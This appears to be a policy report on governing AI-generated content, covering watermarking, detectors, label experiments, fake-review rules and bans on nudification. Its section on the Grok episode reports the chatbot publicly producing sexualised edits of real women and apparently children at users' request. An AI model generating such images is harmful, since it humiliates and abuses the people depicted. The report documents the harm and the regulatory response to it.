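| OpenAI | Eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU, phased in from October; elsewhere only if business customers switch it on | Approved researchers and expert organisations |

The Anthropic row is based on Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, which now lists models released well before the August deadline. On Google's developer forum, a support reply in the thread *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?* first denied that text from the API had a watermark, and a later reply corrected this.

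OpenAI's tests provide the most informative figures from a company rolling out a watermark. With a 1% false-positive target, its detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and 95% of 400-token ones, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. Detection rates for mathematics were substantially lower. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published on 2 December, reports detection rates of 91 to 95% at 256 tokens with a much stricter false-positive target of 0.1%.

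Mistral found that its method worked better than SynthID-Text and textGrain, with a comparable loss of variety between answers. OpenAI found that textGrain matched or beat the other methods it tried, including SynthID-Text. Each company ran its own comparison on its own material, so the rankings are weak evidence of how well the marks would work on hotel reviews. Rewriting the text weakens all such marks, as Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026) explain in *Watermarking*.

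Outsiders can barely check claims about watermarking. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried to find Claude's watermark without the key by asking the model to write a forty-digit number and then pick one of four fruits. A watermark that depends on the preceding tokens should make the model favour certain fruits after certain final digits, however the sentence starts. On Claude Fable 5.1, the share of answers naming the most common fruit varied by 57 percentage points between final digits. However, the model refused 44% of the requests, and refused more often for some digits than others, so the result was inconclusive under the rules fixed in advance. An open model with no watermark also showed variation, of 59 points.

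A later comparison is more convincing. In September, when Anthropic did not yet list Claude Sonnet 5 as watermarked, the swing on that model was 12 points. In November, after Anthropic had listed it, the same prompts produced a swing of 47 points and a pattern much like Fable's, with no refusals. Claude Haiku 4.5, also newly listed, showed no effect. The watermark is probably real, at least on most of these models, but this method cannot show how often Anthropic's detector would find it.

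Even a correct detection of Anthropic's watermark shows only that Claude probably handled the text at some point, not whether Claude wrote it or heavily edited it. A translation by Claude carries the mark throughout, even if a person wrote the original, because Claude generated every word. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that press officers who use Claude to tidy up their own drafts could add an AI watermark to them. Anthropic expects light proofreading to leave too few of Claude's words for the watermark to be detected. A negative result means only that the detector did not find Anthropic's watermark.

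The EU code's plan to connect the companies' detectors would make searching easier, but it would also increase the share of human texts wrongly flagged. If ten detectors each wrongly flag 1% of human texts, and their errors are independent, 9.6% of human texts will be flagged by at least one detector. To keep the combined rate near 1%, each company would have to aim for about 0.1%, and its detector would then miss more marked text.

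### Detectors that judge style

Programs such as Pangram detect machine-written text without a key. Their developers train a model on human and machine writing to tell the two apart. Anthropic mentions two signs of AI text, the construction "this isn't X, it's Y" and frequent use of the word "quietly", but a trained detector weighs many patterns at once. It can flag text from any provider, including those that don't mark their output.

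Published error rates vary widely. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared three commercial detectors and an open-source one on reviews, news, résumés and other genres. Only Pangram kept false positives to 0.5% without losing accuracy. The web study by Visokay and colleagues found that Open Pangram wrongly flagged 4.5% of older pages and missed 28% of machine-written text. Some of the gap may come from the mechanical-looking boilerplate that fills old web pages. A low error rate on clean test passages is therefore weak evidence of how well a detector will work on a platform's actual posts.

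A detector's average error rate can also conceal higher rates for some groups of writers. Liang and colleagues (2023), in *GPT Detectors Are Biased Against Non-Native English Writers*, ran seven detectors on 91 essays written for the TOEFL, an English test for foreign students. On average the detectors classed 61% of these essays as machine-written, yet they made very few errors on essays by American eighth-graders. Many detectors of that time looked for predictable wording, and people with a small vocabulary write more predictably. Those detectors are now old, so the 61% figure shouldn't be applied to current ones, but the risk remains. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* notes that classifiers can have higher false-positive rates for certain groups, and the Rednote and Weibo users who complained of false flags had often followed popular templates.

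Watermarks create a different problem for non-native speakers. Nemecek and colleagues recount that in 2024 OpenAI gave the burden on this group as one reason for holding back an earlier text watermark. If someone writes a letter in Portuguese and has a model translate it, the translation will carry a genuine watermark. The detector will flag it correctly, but a reader may wrongly conclude that the ideas came from the model too. When Nemecek and colleagues wrote in September, no provider had published results by language or user group.

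### How many flags are wrong

A false-positive rate of 1% does not mean that 1% of accusations are false. That share also depends on how much machine-written text there is to find. Take a million posts and a detector that catches 90% of machine text and wrongly flags 1% of human text:

| | 20% of posts are machine-written | 2% of posts are machine-written |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-written posts flagged | 180,000 | 18,000 |
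| Human posts flagged | 8,000 | 9,800 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | about 4% | about 35% |

The detector's error rates are the same in both columns, but a larger share of its flags are wrong when machine text is rare, because there is more human text to flag by mistake and less machine text to flag correctly. With Open Pangram's two error rates from the web study, 20% of flags would be wrong in the left-hand column and 75% in the right-hand one.

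Cutting false positives helps much more here than catching more machine text. If 2% of posts were machine-written, a detector with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would be wrong in only about 5% of its flags. A detector that caught every machine-written post but still flagged 1% of human ones would be wrong in about a third of its flags. A watermark detector can in theory reach a very low false-positive rate by using a high *z* threshold, but it would then miss short texts.

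A platform that uses flags to choose which accounts to inspect can tolerate a fairly high share of errors. If it deletes posts or withholds payment based on a flag alone, it penalizes honest writers whenever the flag is wrong. These errors also weaken deterrence, because people have less reason to behave well if they may be penalized regardless of what they did.

### The gap left by open-weight models

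Watermarks of this kind are added by the software that picks the words. Google or Anthropic controls that software when it runs the model, but a hotel owner who runs an open-weight model on a private computer can leave the watermark out. The developer can't add one later because it never sees the text. According to Puccetti, some open-weight models, including ones from Mistral and DeepSeek, perform comparably to closed models, so a fraudster loses little by switching to one.

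Researchers have tried to train models so that the parameters themselves produce a watermark, without separate software. But anyone who has the parameters can train them further, and Puccetti stresses that individuals can create new models with different abilities this way. He still opposes restricting open-weight models to solve the problem.

The gap matters most for deliberate deception. If half of all fake reviews come from unmarked models and a detector finds 80% of the marked ones, it catches 40% overall, and less once fraudsters learn which models to avoid. The New York lawyers who used ChatGPT were not trying to avoid marked models, and a detector might well have flagged a long passage in their brief. Watermarking therefore raises *q* in the earlier calculation (the chance of being caught) more for careless people than for determined ones. Style detectors catch some of what watermark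 detectors miss, with the error rates given above.

### The banknote precedent

Central banks have had more success with a machine-readable mark. Many banknotes carry a pattern of small rings that stops colour copiers from reproducing them. The computer scientist Markus Kuhn identified it in 2002 and named it the EURion constellation. Image programs such as Adobe Photoshop also detect banknotes, using a separate system that a group of central banks developed and offered to manufacturers.

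This was workable partly because only central banks issue genuine notes, so they could put the pattern on every new design. Few companies made colour copiers or leading image software, and adding the check lost them almost no customers, since hardly anyone has a lawful need for a realistic copy of a banknote. A false alarm does little harm for the same reason. The check also runs automatically inside the machine the counterfeiter wants to use, before a copy exists, so shopkeepers don't have to look for the rings.

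Text shares only some of these conditions. A handful of providers serve most chatbot users, and the largest have agreed to add marks. But they use different keys and keep their detectors private, and anyone with an open-weight model has, in effect, a copier without the check. People also have many lawful reasons to generate text, so software cannot simply refuse to produce or display it. Someone must decide what each flag means, and a wrong decision can lower a student's grade or lose a writer a sale.

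The incentives also differ, because a central bank marks its own genuine product and wants the mark to last, while a text watermark identifies output whose user may prefer that nobody recognise it. A closer equivalent would be for newspapers and other publishers to sign their own work. C2PA allows this for files, but the signature would still be lost when someone copied a paragraph. Even on banknotes, the pattern mainly stops people with ordinary office equipment. Central banks still depend on special paper, holograms and the police to stop professional counterfeiters.

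## What a label does to its readers

A platform can use a watermark or a detector to identify text that a model probably wrote, but labeling that text limits harm only if readers respond to the label. They may notice it and accept that AI made the content, doubt the content's claims, resist being persuaded by it, or decide not to share it. These responses are easy to confuse, but labels often produce one without the others.

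### Noticing the label

Most people who read a label believe it. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) told some participants that an AI model had written the text they were reading, and 94.6% believed this. Most participants who read the same text without a label could not tell that AI had written it: 39% thought a person had, 31% thought AI had, and the rest were unsure.

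Outside experiments, many people never see the label. Even in *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025), where participants had only one post to look at, some said they had at first missed a small banner under the image. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), a study of AI content on Instagram and TikTok, found that Instagram users often have to expand a post's description to find the AI label. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) reports on focus groups with 18 people from the EU and the United States, many of whom had not noticed AI labels even on platforms that already used them.

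### Belief and persuasion

AI labels make readers a little more doubtful that content is accurate. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) has the best sample. It surveyed 3,861 British adults in mid-2024, using a panel recruited at random from a list of postal addresses, while most such experiments rely on volunteers. Participants read an article about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, on a page that looked like BBC News. For about half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and a sentence stating that ChatGPT had generated it.

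The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, about 4% of the scale's range. It lowered interest in the policy by about 3% of the range, but had no measurable effect on support for the policy or on concern about misinformation in general. Half of the participants had first read a short, neutral explanation of generative AI. The label's effect on perceived accuracy was 0.16 points smaller among them, or roughly 0.08 points compared with 0.24 for the other half. Much of the distrust may therefore come from unfamiliarity with generative AI.

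Gallegos and colleagues tested persuasion more directly, with 1,601 Americans in July 2024. Each participant rated their support for one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They then read a message by GPT-4o in favour of the policy and rated their support again. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about who wrote it.

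On average, the message moved opinion by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed this by 0.11 points compared with no label, with a 95% interval from −1.73 to 1.96. Even at the low end of that interval, the label would have reduced the message's effect by less than a fifth. The effects of the AI and human labels differed by about one point, which was not statistically significant.

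Gallegos and colleagues found no significant change in perceived accuracy either, which conflicts with the British result. The labels' wording may explain the difference, since "expert AI model" is more flattering than "ChatGPT". The two experiments agree on persuasion. Readers can apparently trust a text slightly less and still find its argument convincing.

This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes labels will make propaganda less persuasive, but the experiment didn't test propaganda itself. The researchers corrected factual errors in the messages by hand and chose topics on which few people had firm views. They also suspect that the source matters less for logical, evidence-based messages than for personal appeals. A label might do more to weaken an invented eyewitness account, because the reader has to trust that the witness exists.

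### Sharing, and the wording of the label

Wittenberg and colleagues ran two experiments with a total of 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each participant saw one social media post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading. In the first experiment, an "AI-generated" label lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations. If belief follows a bell curve, the average person who saw the label believed the claim about as much as someone at the 44th percentile of the group without labels.

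The same label lowered people's stated willingness to share the post by only 0.04 standard deviations, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero (95% interval −0.15 to 0.08). It had no clear effect on liking or commenting either. People may share a post they don't believe because they find it entertaining or personally relevant.

The researchers compared this origin label, which describes how the content was made, with harm labels, which warn that it may mislead. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, made a similar comparison with 877 German Instagram users in April 2025. They showed each participant twelve posts, half of them with AI images, and asked whether the pictured event had really happened.

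| Label on an AI image | Change in belief (standard deviations) | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| "AI-generated" | −0.14 | Wittenberg and colleagues, October 2023 |
| "False" | −0.23 | Wittenberg and colleagues, October 2023 |
| "Manipulated" | −0.27 | Wittenberg and colleagues, October 2023 |
| AI-generated and could mislead people | −0.34 | Wittenberg and colleagues, December 2023 |
| "AI-generated" | −0.27 | Pawelczyk and colleagues, April 2025 |
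| "Misleading" | −0.28 | Pawelczyk and colleagues, April 2025 |

In the American experiments, warnings seem to work somewhat better than plain origin labels, although the difference between "False" and "AI-generated" was not statistically significant. In the first experiment, labels that didn't mention AI also reduced people's willingness to share and like the post. The effects on sharing and liking tended to be smaller in the second experiment.

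The German experiment found no difference between the two kinds of label in whether participants believed the picture. However, the smaller text under "Misleading" also stated that AI had generated the media, so the experiment compared an origin label with an origin label plus a warning, rather than with a warning alone.

A platform can add an origin label automatically when it finds a watermark. A warning, like the one on a cigarette packet, requires somebody to establish that there is a danger, which for a text means checking the facts. The EU and China have built their rules around origin labels, which take less work to apply than warnings but do less to discourage sharing.

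### Side effects of partial labelling

Readers treat an origin label as evidence of whether a claim is true, although it contains no information about that. Höltervennhoff and colleagues showed 24 posts to each of 1,354 people in the United States and the EU. The posts combined true and false claims with AI-generated and human-made images. One group saw no labels, another saw correct labels on all the AI images, and a third group saw labels of which a third were deliberately wrong.

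The labels slightly helped participants reject false claims with AI images, as lawmakers want. Participants rejected 84.9% of these claims when the image had a label and 82.1% when it did not. But people who saw labels were less likely to believe true claims with AI images, and more likely to believe false claims with human-made images. They seem to have taken a label as a sign that a claim was false and the lack of one as a sign that it was true.

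On balance, the labels made people marginally worse at telling true from false. The researchers measured this ability as

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

where *H* is the share of true claims that a participant believes, *F* is the share of false claims that she believes, and *z* converts each share into a position on a bell curve. Somebody who guesses has a *d′* of zero. The average was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them, a difference that only just reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.046). For a person with no leaning towards either answer, it would mean getting about 58% of the claims right instead of 59%. Even so, 76% of the participants who had seen labels wanted them on real platforms.

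Pawelczyk and colleagues found a similar spillover. They labelled only three of the six AI images, and people who had seen labels believed the unlabelled images slightly more, by 0.057 standard deviations. This is about a fifth of a label's direct effect, but it applies to every unlabelled image. If a label lowers belief in a false image by 0.27 standard deviations and its absence raises belief by 0.057, the two effects cancel out when platforms label about 17% of all false images, including those made without AI.

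Platforms may not reach that level. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk and Karahalios, 2026) cites an audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in which only 33% of the deepfakes that experts identified carried a platform's label. Even among test uploads with standard AI marks, only 61% received a label. If platforms label a third of AI fakes, AI would have to account for just over half of all false images before labels lowered average belief in falsehoods.

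This calculation assumes that the spillover increases belief in false images as much as in unlabelled images in general. Pawelczyk and colleagues confirmed an increase only for authentic photographs, which people should believe. The increase for unlabelled AI images was about half as large and might be due to chance. The spillover may also be weaker for text. According to Höltervennhoff and colleagues, an earlier experiment by Altay and Gilardi on news headlines found no spillover.

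The loss of trust in true content is better established for text. In the same headline experiment, an AI label lowered trust even when the headline was true, because readers assumed that AI had written the whole article. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Long et al., 2025) tested public-health messages on 1,500 people and found that an AI disclosure at the start made the messages less credible and reduced the information people retained by 17%. A health agency that disclosed its use of a model to draft sound advice would therefore leave the public less informed than if it had not disclosed it.

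An experiment in China found that labels raised belief in misinformation. Between March and May 2024, 433 people rated short health posts in the style of the social network Weibo, four accurate and four false. GPT-4 had written all eight, and the survey software randomly chose which ones carried a red label identifying them as AI-generated. The label lowered the credibility of the accurate posts by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale and raised the credibility of the false ones. The researchers suggest that the label made the false claims seem objective, because many people regard machines as unbiased and Chinese attitudes to AI are comparatively favourable.

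The Chinese result has another possible explanation. The researchers had chosen accurate posts that people in a pretest found credible and false posts that people found hard to believe, so a label that only made readers less sure of their judgement would push both sets of ratings towards the middle. The study used only four false posts, and labels lowered belief in false claims in the American and European image experiments. The result therefore needs more testing before it gives reason to expect labels to make false posts more believable.

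### What happens on real platforms

Participants in survey experiments have to look at a post and then say what they would do with it. In a real feed, people may scroll past within seconds, and they may stop noticing labels after seeing hundreds of them. Wittenberg and colleagues expect that labels could have smaller effects there. The researchers also knew which images were AI-generated and misleading, but platforms often don't.

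*Made with AI* (Carney, Riveros and Tully, 2024), a field study of TikTok, compared posts from before and after the platform began requiring disclosure of AI content, and found that disclosure reduced engagement. Several other studies found fewer likes, according to Sherlock Communications' *How Are Audiences Reacting To AI Content Labels?*, though the evidence as a whole is mixed.

In eight further experiments, Carney and colleagues traced the loss to viewers feeling less connected to the creator, partly because they assumed the creator had made less effort. Doubts about quality did not explain the loss. Copenhagen Business School's *AI labels reduce social media engagement* reports a similar result for identical posts with and without a label. The loss was substantial for fully generated content and much smaller for content that AI had only enhanced.

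These findings don't necessarily contradict the American survey, in which an origin label hardly affected sharing. People often like a post to reward the person who posted it, while the survey used striking fakes whose sources were blurred or unfamiliar.

*AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* reports no significant difference in engagement between labelled and unlabelled AI posts on TikTok. About half of the AI posts in the study had no label. This comparison is weaker evidence because creators mostly decide whether to label their posts, and those who do may differ from those who don't. Likes also vary so much from post to post that detecting a small difference requires a very large sample.

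In the earlier calculation, a label works by lowering *g*, the deployer's gain. Suppose a label reduces a post's likes by a tenth and income falls by the same proportion. A filler post that would have earned a dollar then earns 90 cents. If it costs ten cents to produce and place, the label hardly affects the decision to publish. An honest creator would lose the same percentage and so have a reason not to disclose using AI.

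The best field evidence on labelled text is commercial. *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, by Choi, Ghose and colleagues, reports a randomised experiment with 152,634 users of an Asian car-sales site between November 2024 and August 2025. Some users saw a summary of customer reviews that listed a car's strengths and weaknesses. Labelling this summary "AI-Generated" raised the share of car-page visits that led to a dealer appointment from about 2.5% to 3.0%, but halved the share that led to a purchase, from 0.10% to 0.05%.

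Choi and colleagues suggest this happens because buyers assume the AI has read a great many reviews. The label would then make the strengths more convincing at first and the weaknesses more worrying when it is time to pay. When the summary listed only strengths, the label lowered appointments slightly and left purchases unchanged. The purchase figures rest on only 70 sales without the label and 38 with it, so the size of the fall is uncertain. Still, the experiment gives reason to doubt that an AI label always reduces trust. A dishonest shop could even benefit from putting the label on an invented summary of reviews.

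### Two older disclosure rules

EU consumer law requires influencers to disclose advertising. National authorities checked 576 influencers, and the European Commission published the results in February 2024. Of these influencers, 97% posted commercial content, but only one in five systematically labelled it as advertising.

Influencers, like deployers of generated text, know something about their content that their audience doesn't, and may lose attention by disclosing it. The check suggests that people often fail to declare their own conduct when required to, even when they are public figures whom regulators can easily find. The share of AI content that goes unlabelled need not be as high as four-fifths, because providers can mark their output automatically, whereas no software can read a private advertising contract. The check did not measure whether followers who saw a label trusted the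 recommendation less.

In July 2016 Vermont became the first US state to make companies label genetically modified food. *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food* (Jane Kolodinsky and Jayson Lusk, 2018) compared surveys from Vermont and the rest of the country before and after the change. Opposition to genetically modified food fell by 19% in Vermont relative to elsewhere, although critics had feared that shoppers would read the label as a warning. A federal law overrode Vermont's within weeks. Some manufacturers had put the labels on packages nationwide, so people in the comparison group probably saw some too.

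The result shows that an origin label does not have to create a lasting stigma. It also fits the British finding that readers who had just learned about generative AI held the label against the article less. If AI labels become equally familiar, readers may mark down honest work less, but any caution the labels encourage towards filler and propaganda may also fade.

The comparison is limited because Kolodinsky and Lusk measured attitudes to a technology, not whether shoppers bought a particular product or believed a particular claim. Regulators had also judged the modified ingredients on sale to be safe, so shoppers lost little by worrying less about them. Generated text ranges from checked health advice to fraud, and a reader who is used to the label still has to find out which kind she is reading.

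## Bans on particular content and duties to remove it

Unlike a label, which leaves content online for readers to judge, a ban aims to prevent the content or have it removed. Lawmakers have to define what they forbid, someone has to find or report it, and platforms that must remove it need a deadline. A ban can reduce only the harms its definition covers. Filler and careless mistakes are hard to define and mostly lawful, so recent bans have concentrated on deception and on sexual images made without consent.

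| Rule | What it targets | Who finds the content | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fake-review rule | Reviews that misrepresent the reviewer or the experience | The regulator, helped by complaints | None | 53,088 dollars per violation |
| US Take It Down Act | Intimate images, real or generated, published without consent | The person in the image | 48 hours after a valid request | 53,088 dollars per violation for platforms, prison for people who post |
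| India's IT Rules | Unlawful content of any kind, including text | Courts and authorised officials | Three hours after an order | Loss of safe harbour |
| EU nudification ban | AI systems that make intimate images without consent | National authorities, the AI Office and complainants | None, since nobody may offer or use the system | 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover |

### Fake reviews

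The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, has had a rule against fake reviews since October 2024. Inside Privacy's *FTC issues warning letters for violations of Consumer Reviews Rule* explains that the rule also covers reviews by insiders and relatives who don't disclose their connection, rewards for reviews that express a particular opinion, and the suppression of negative reviews.

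The FTC's rule on fake reviews applies to a false review whether a person or a model wrote it. The FTC therefore doesn't need a watermark or a detector to prove a violation. If two hundred reviews praise a hotel, it is enough to show that the reviewers never stayed there or don't exist. A booking site does not break the rule merely by hosting the reviews.

The rule lets the FTC go straight to federal court and seek a penalty for each violation, as National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026) points out. In the earlier example, a fake review earned the hotel owner three dollars and cost ten cents. If every review counts as a violation and the court imposes the maximum penalty, fining the owner for one review in about 18,000 would wipe out the profit from all of them.

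By late December 2025, the FTC had alleged a violation of the rule in only one case, according to DLA Piper (2025). That case, against Growth Cave, focused on false claims about earnings and involved testimonials from people who had failed to make a disclosure. On 22 December, the FTC sent warning letters to ten companies that it did not name. In *FTC Consumer Review Rule Enforcement* (2026), KJK interprets the letters as a sign of stricter enforcement to come. The letters imposed no fines and, because the companies were not named, did not harm their reputations, so the warnings mainly affect how likely the companies think a fine is.

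The FTC accused Rytr, an AI writing service, of giving customers the means to generate false reviews, and Rytr settled in 2024. DLA Piper reports that a year later the agency found the company not responsible for such reviews. The rule still applies to businesses that create, buy or sell fake reviews, but they are far more numerous than AI providers and harder to find.

### Removal within hours

The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic generated ones. It gave platforms a year to set up a process for removing them. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) describes the range of services covered as broad, including websites and apps that provide a forum for users' posts.

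The person in the image must find it and send the platform a signed request that identifies the image and states in good faith that it appeared without consent. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had 48 hours to remove the image and any identical copies they know of. The Act does not cover written descriptions, such as a machine-written sexual story about a real person. The limit to identical copies is also a weakness, because someone with an image generator can produce a new picture in seconds, and the victim must then find it and send another request.

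Some evidence suggests that a legal duty changes how platforms respond. In *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024), Qiwei and colleagues posted 50 generated nude images on X and reported half as copyright violations and half as non-consensual nudity. US copyright law already made platforms act on complaints or risk liability. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright within about a day, but none of the other 25 in three weeks. The experiment was small and covered one platform, though the images in the two groups were similar.

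Enforcement of the new duty began with warnings. JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 'nudify' websites* (2026) reports that the FTC wrote in May to 12 "nudify" websites, which use AI to undress people in photographs. In the letter, the FTC criticised such sites for giving people no way to request removal, but said this was not a formal finding that they broke the law. In September the FTC was still inviting complaints in its *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). No lawsuit over the removal duty appears to have followed by early December.

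*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) compared the number of posts on a board of the anonymous forum 4chan after Congress passed the Act in April 2025 with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other forums used to estimate how many posts the board would have received otherwise. Posts rose significantly above that estimate, and 86.1% of the posts sampled asked for fake sexual images of real people. The study is a poor test of the removal duty because that duty began a year later. An outage had also disrupted 4chan that April, and a large deepfake site closed in early May, which may have sent its users elsewhere. The study does suggest that passing the Act was not enough to deter people from requesting these images.

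India sets a much shorter deadline. Since February 2026, platforms have had three hours, instead of 36, to remove unlawful content after a court order or a notice from an authorised official. For intimate images, the limit is two hours after a complaint. India's labelling rules exclude text, but the three-hour rule includes it. The laws behind that rule cover matters that are open to dispute, such as defamation and public order.

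Shorter deadlines help most when content spreads quickly and is plainly unlawful. A sexual image can reach thousands of people in two days. But a three-hour deadline can expire overnight, before a reviewer who reads the language or knows the politics has seen the post.

### The Grok episode

Around the turn of 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter photographs of women, with replies such as "put her in a bikini". Grok posted the altered pictures publicly, and some showed children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated that figure from a sample of Grok's images. It covers sexualised pictures that appeared to show children, some of which may not meet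 the legal definition of child sexual abuse material.

Ofcom, the British media regulator, contacted X on 5 January and demanded an explanation by 9 January, according to RTTNews' *UK's Ofcom launches probe into X over online safety concerns*. On 9 January Grok began limiting image generation to paying subscribers. Subscribers could still use it to undress women in images, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Grok Nudify Controversy* notes. A news report carried by LexisNexis described a noticeable fall in explicit deepfakes within days but gave no count.

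Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia followed a day later. India said X had deleted thousands of posts and hundreds of accounts after India complained. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Dawn's *Musk's Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash* reports that 28 civil society groups urged Apple and Google on 14 January to ban X and Grok from their app stores. Neither company appears to have done so.

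California's attorney general also opened an investigation on 14 January. Hours later, X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, including for paying users, according to Storyboard18's *X restricts Grok's image edits after backlash over sexualised AI content*. DW reports that X also introduced a geographical block on generating such images, which the company said applied where they are illegal.

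Each change followed pressure, but too many kinds of pressure came at once to say which was decisive. The limit to subscribers came on the day of Ofcom's deadline, by which time governments on several continents had condemned the images. The wider restriction came after two national blocks, a British investigation and the appeal to the app stores. California acted last, but X may already have been building the filter by then. The geographical block is the best evidence that law mattered, because its boundaries depended on the law. No regulator had yet fined X over the images, so any legal effect must have come from the threat of penalties or from the national blocks.

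In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit material was still available on Grok despite the restrictions. In July, Mike Masnick of the technology site Techdirt recounted that police had arrested several people for using Grok to make child abuse images, in some cases after X had reported them. By then people had sued xAI for damages, and xAI had sued a user.

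The formal investigations have moved much more slowly than X did. Ofcom welcomed X's change on 15 January but kept its case open, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*. It narrowed the case to illegal content in October and has made no findings so far. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) lists the possible penalties, which include a fine of up to 10% of X's worldwide revenue. In the most serious cases, a court could also order advertisers and payment companies to withdraw from X, or internet providers to block the site.

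The European Commission's investigation under the Digital Services Act was still open in early December. The Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that X did not assess Grok in any of its three annual risk reports, and that it classed the spread of child abuse material as a low risk in one of them. Risk assessments will reveal few problems before they become scandals if a platform can leave out an integrated chatbot.

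### The EU ban on nudification systems

Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI 'nudifier' apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) reports that EU lawmakers agreed in May to ban nudification systems, following the outrage over Grok. The ban targets the systems that make the images, whereas a removal duty applies only after an image is published. This approach suits a harm that labels cannot prevent, because a fake nude can humiliate its subject even if every viewer knows it is fake.

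Since 2 December 2026 nobody may sell, supply or use an AI system in the EU to make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without explicit consent. The consent must be specific to that use (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A parallel clause covers child sexual abuse material. The ban extends to general-purpose systems that lack reasonable safety measures (Law Society of Ireland, 2026, *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps*), so a provider cannot avoid it by showing that its chatbot has other uses.

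Mantzarlis and Shultz (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, checked the ten most-visited nudification websites on the morning the ban began and could still open nine of them in Germany and Italy. The sites had drawn 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. Their main safeguard was asking users to confirm that they had consent. The reporters tested ten sites with a photorealistic picture of a nonexistent person. None rejected it because of its content, and six produced a nude image for free.

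These results show weak safeguards, but they don't quite prove a violation, because the ban protects identifiable people and the test picture did not show a real person. Mantzarlis and Shultz suggest that regulators will need either to see how the sites process uploads or to have a legal way to test them with photographs donated by volunteers. A check on the first day also cannot show whether the ban will work. Only one leading site, which operated under Estonian law, appeared to have gone offline, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026).

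Regulators may have more success approaching the companies the sites depend on. Mantzarlis and Shultz found that the sites used services from Google and Cloudflare, and that Meta ran advertisements for the platform behind one of them. The European Commission announced in *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* that it had asked Google, Apple and Meta how they prevent such apps from spreading. These companies are easy to find and have a lot to lose. The underlying models are harder to withdraw, because at least two sites appeared to run Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

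### The free-speech case against bans

American courts give governments considerable freedom to punish false advertising, so the fake-review rule is fairly secure legally. They give governments much less freedom to ban political falsehoods. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals and refused to treat false statements in general as unprotected. A law that restricts speech because of its content usually has to pass strict scrutiny, which requires the state to have a compelling reason for the law and to use the least restrictive means of achieving its aim.

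In 2024 California passed two laws against election deepfakes. One banned certain deceptive election content, and the other required large platforms to remove or label it. Christopher Kohls, who had posted a parody advertisement with a cloned voice of Kamala Harris, challenged both. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, a federal judge blocked most of the first law in October 2024 and struck it down in August 2025 for violating the First Amendment's free speech protections. The judge regarded counterspeech, such as a candidate's public correction, as a less restrictive remedy. The judge also struck down the second law, because it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for users' posts.

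Defenders of such laws reply that a correction may come too late if a fake recording appears the night before a vote. That is a good argument for a narrow law covering the last days of a campaign and deliberate lies about, say, where to vote, but a less convincing one for bans that last months and also apply to jokes.

Compelled labels raise a related objection, since the state forces people to add words to their own speech. California's law let satirists escape the ban if they added a disclaimer, but the required lettering was so large that it would have filled the screen of Kohls's video. The Supreme Court is more tolerant of required factual disclosures in advertising. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), such requirements need only be reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. A requirement to put a short "AI-generated" notice on an advertisement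 would probably be upheld. A required label on a political essay is more doubtful, because in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995) the Court protected the right to hand out anonymous leaflets, and a writer's use of AI is arguably a similar private fact about how a text was produced.

Bans on intimate images have a better chance in court. The supreme courts of Illinois, Vermont and Minnesota have upheld laws against publishing real ones without consent. Officials can determine whether someone consented without judging whether a political claim is true, and counterspeech cannot undo the exposure. However, a generated image does not reveal the person's real body, so the privacy reasoning in those cases does not fully apply.

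A ban with a worthy aim can still be too broad. In July 2026 xAI sued to block Minnesota's ban on nudification technology. Masnick thinks people should shun such apps and their users, but he considers the law badly drafted and clearly unconstitutional. He argues that it does nothing to build a norm against the apps and lets Musk pose as a martyr for free speech.

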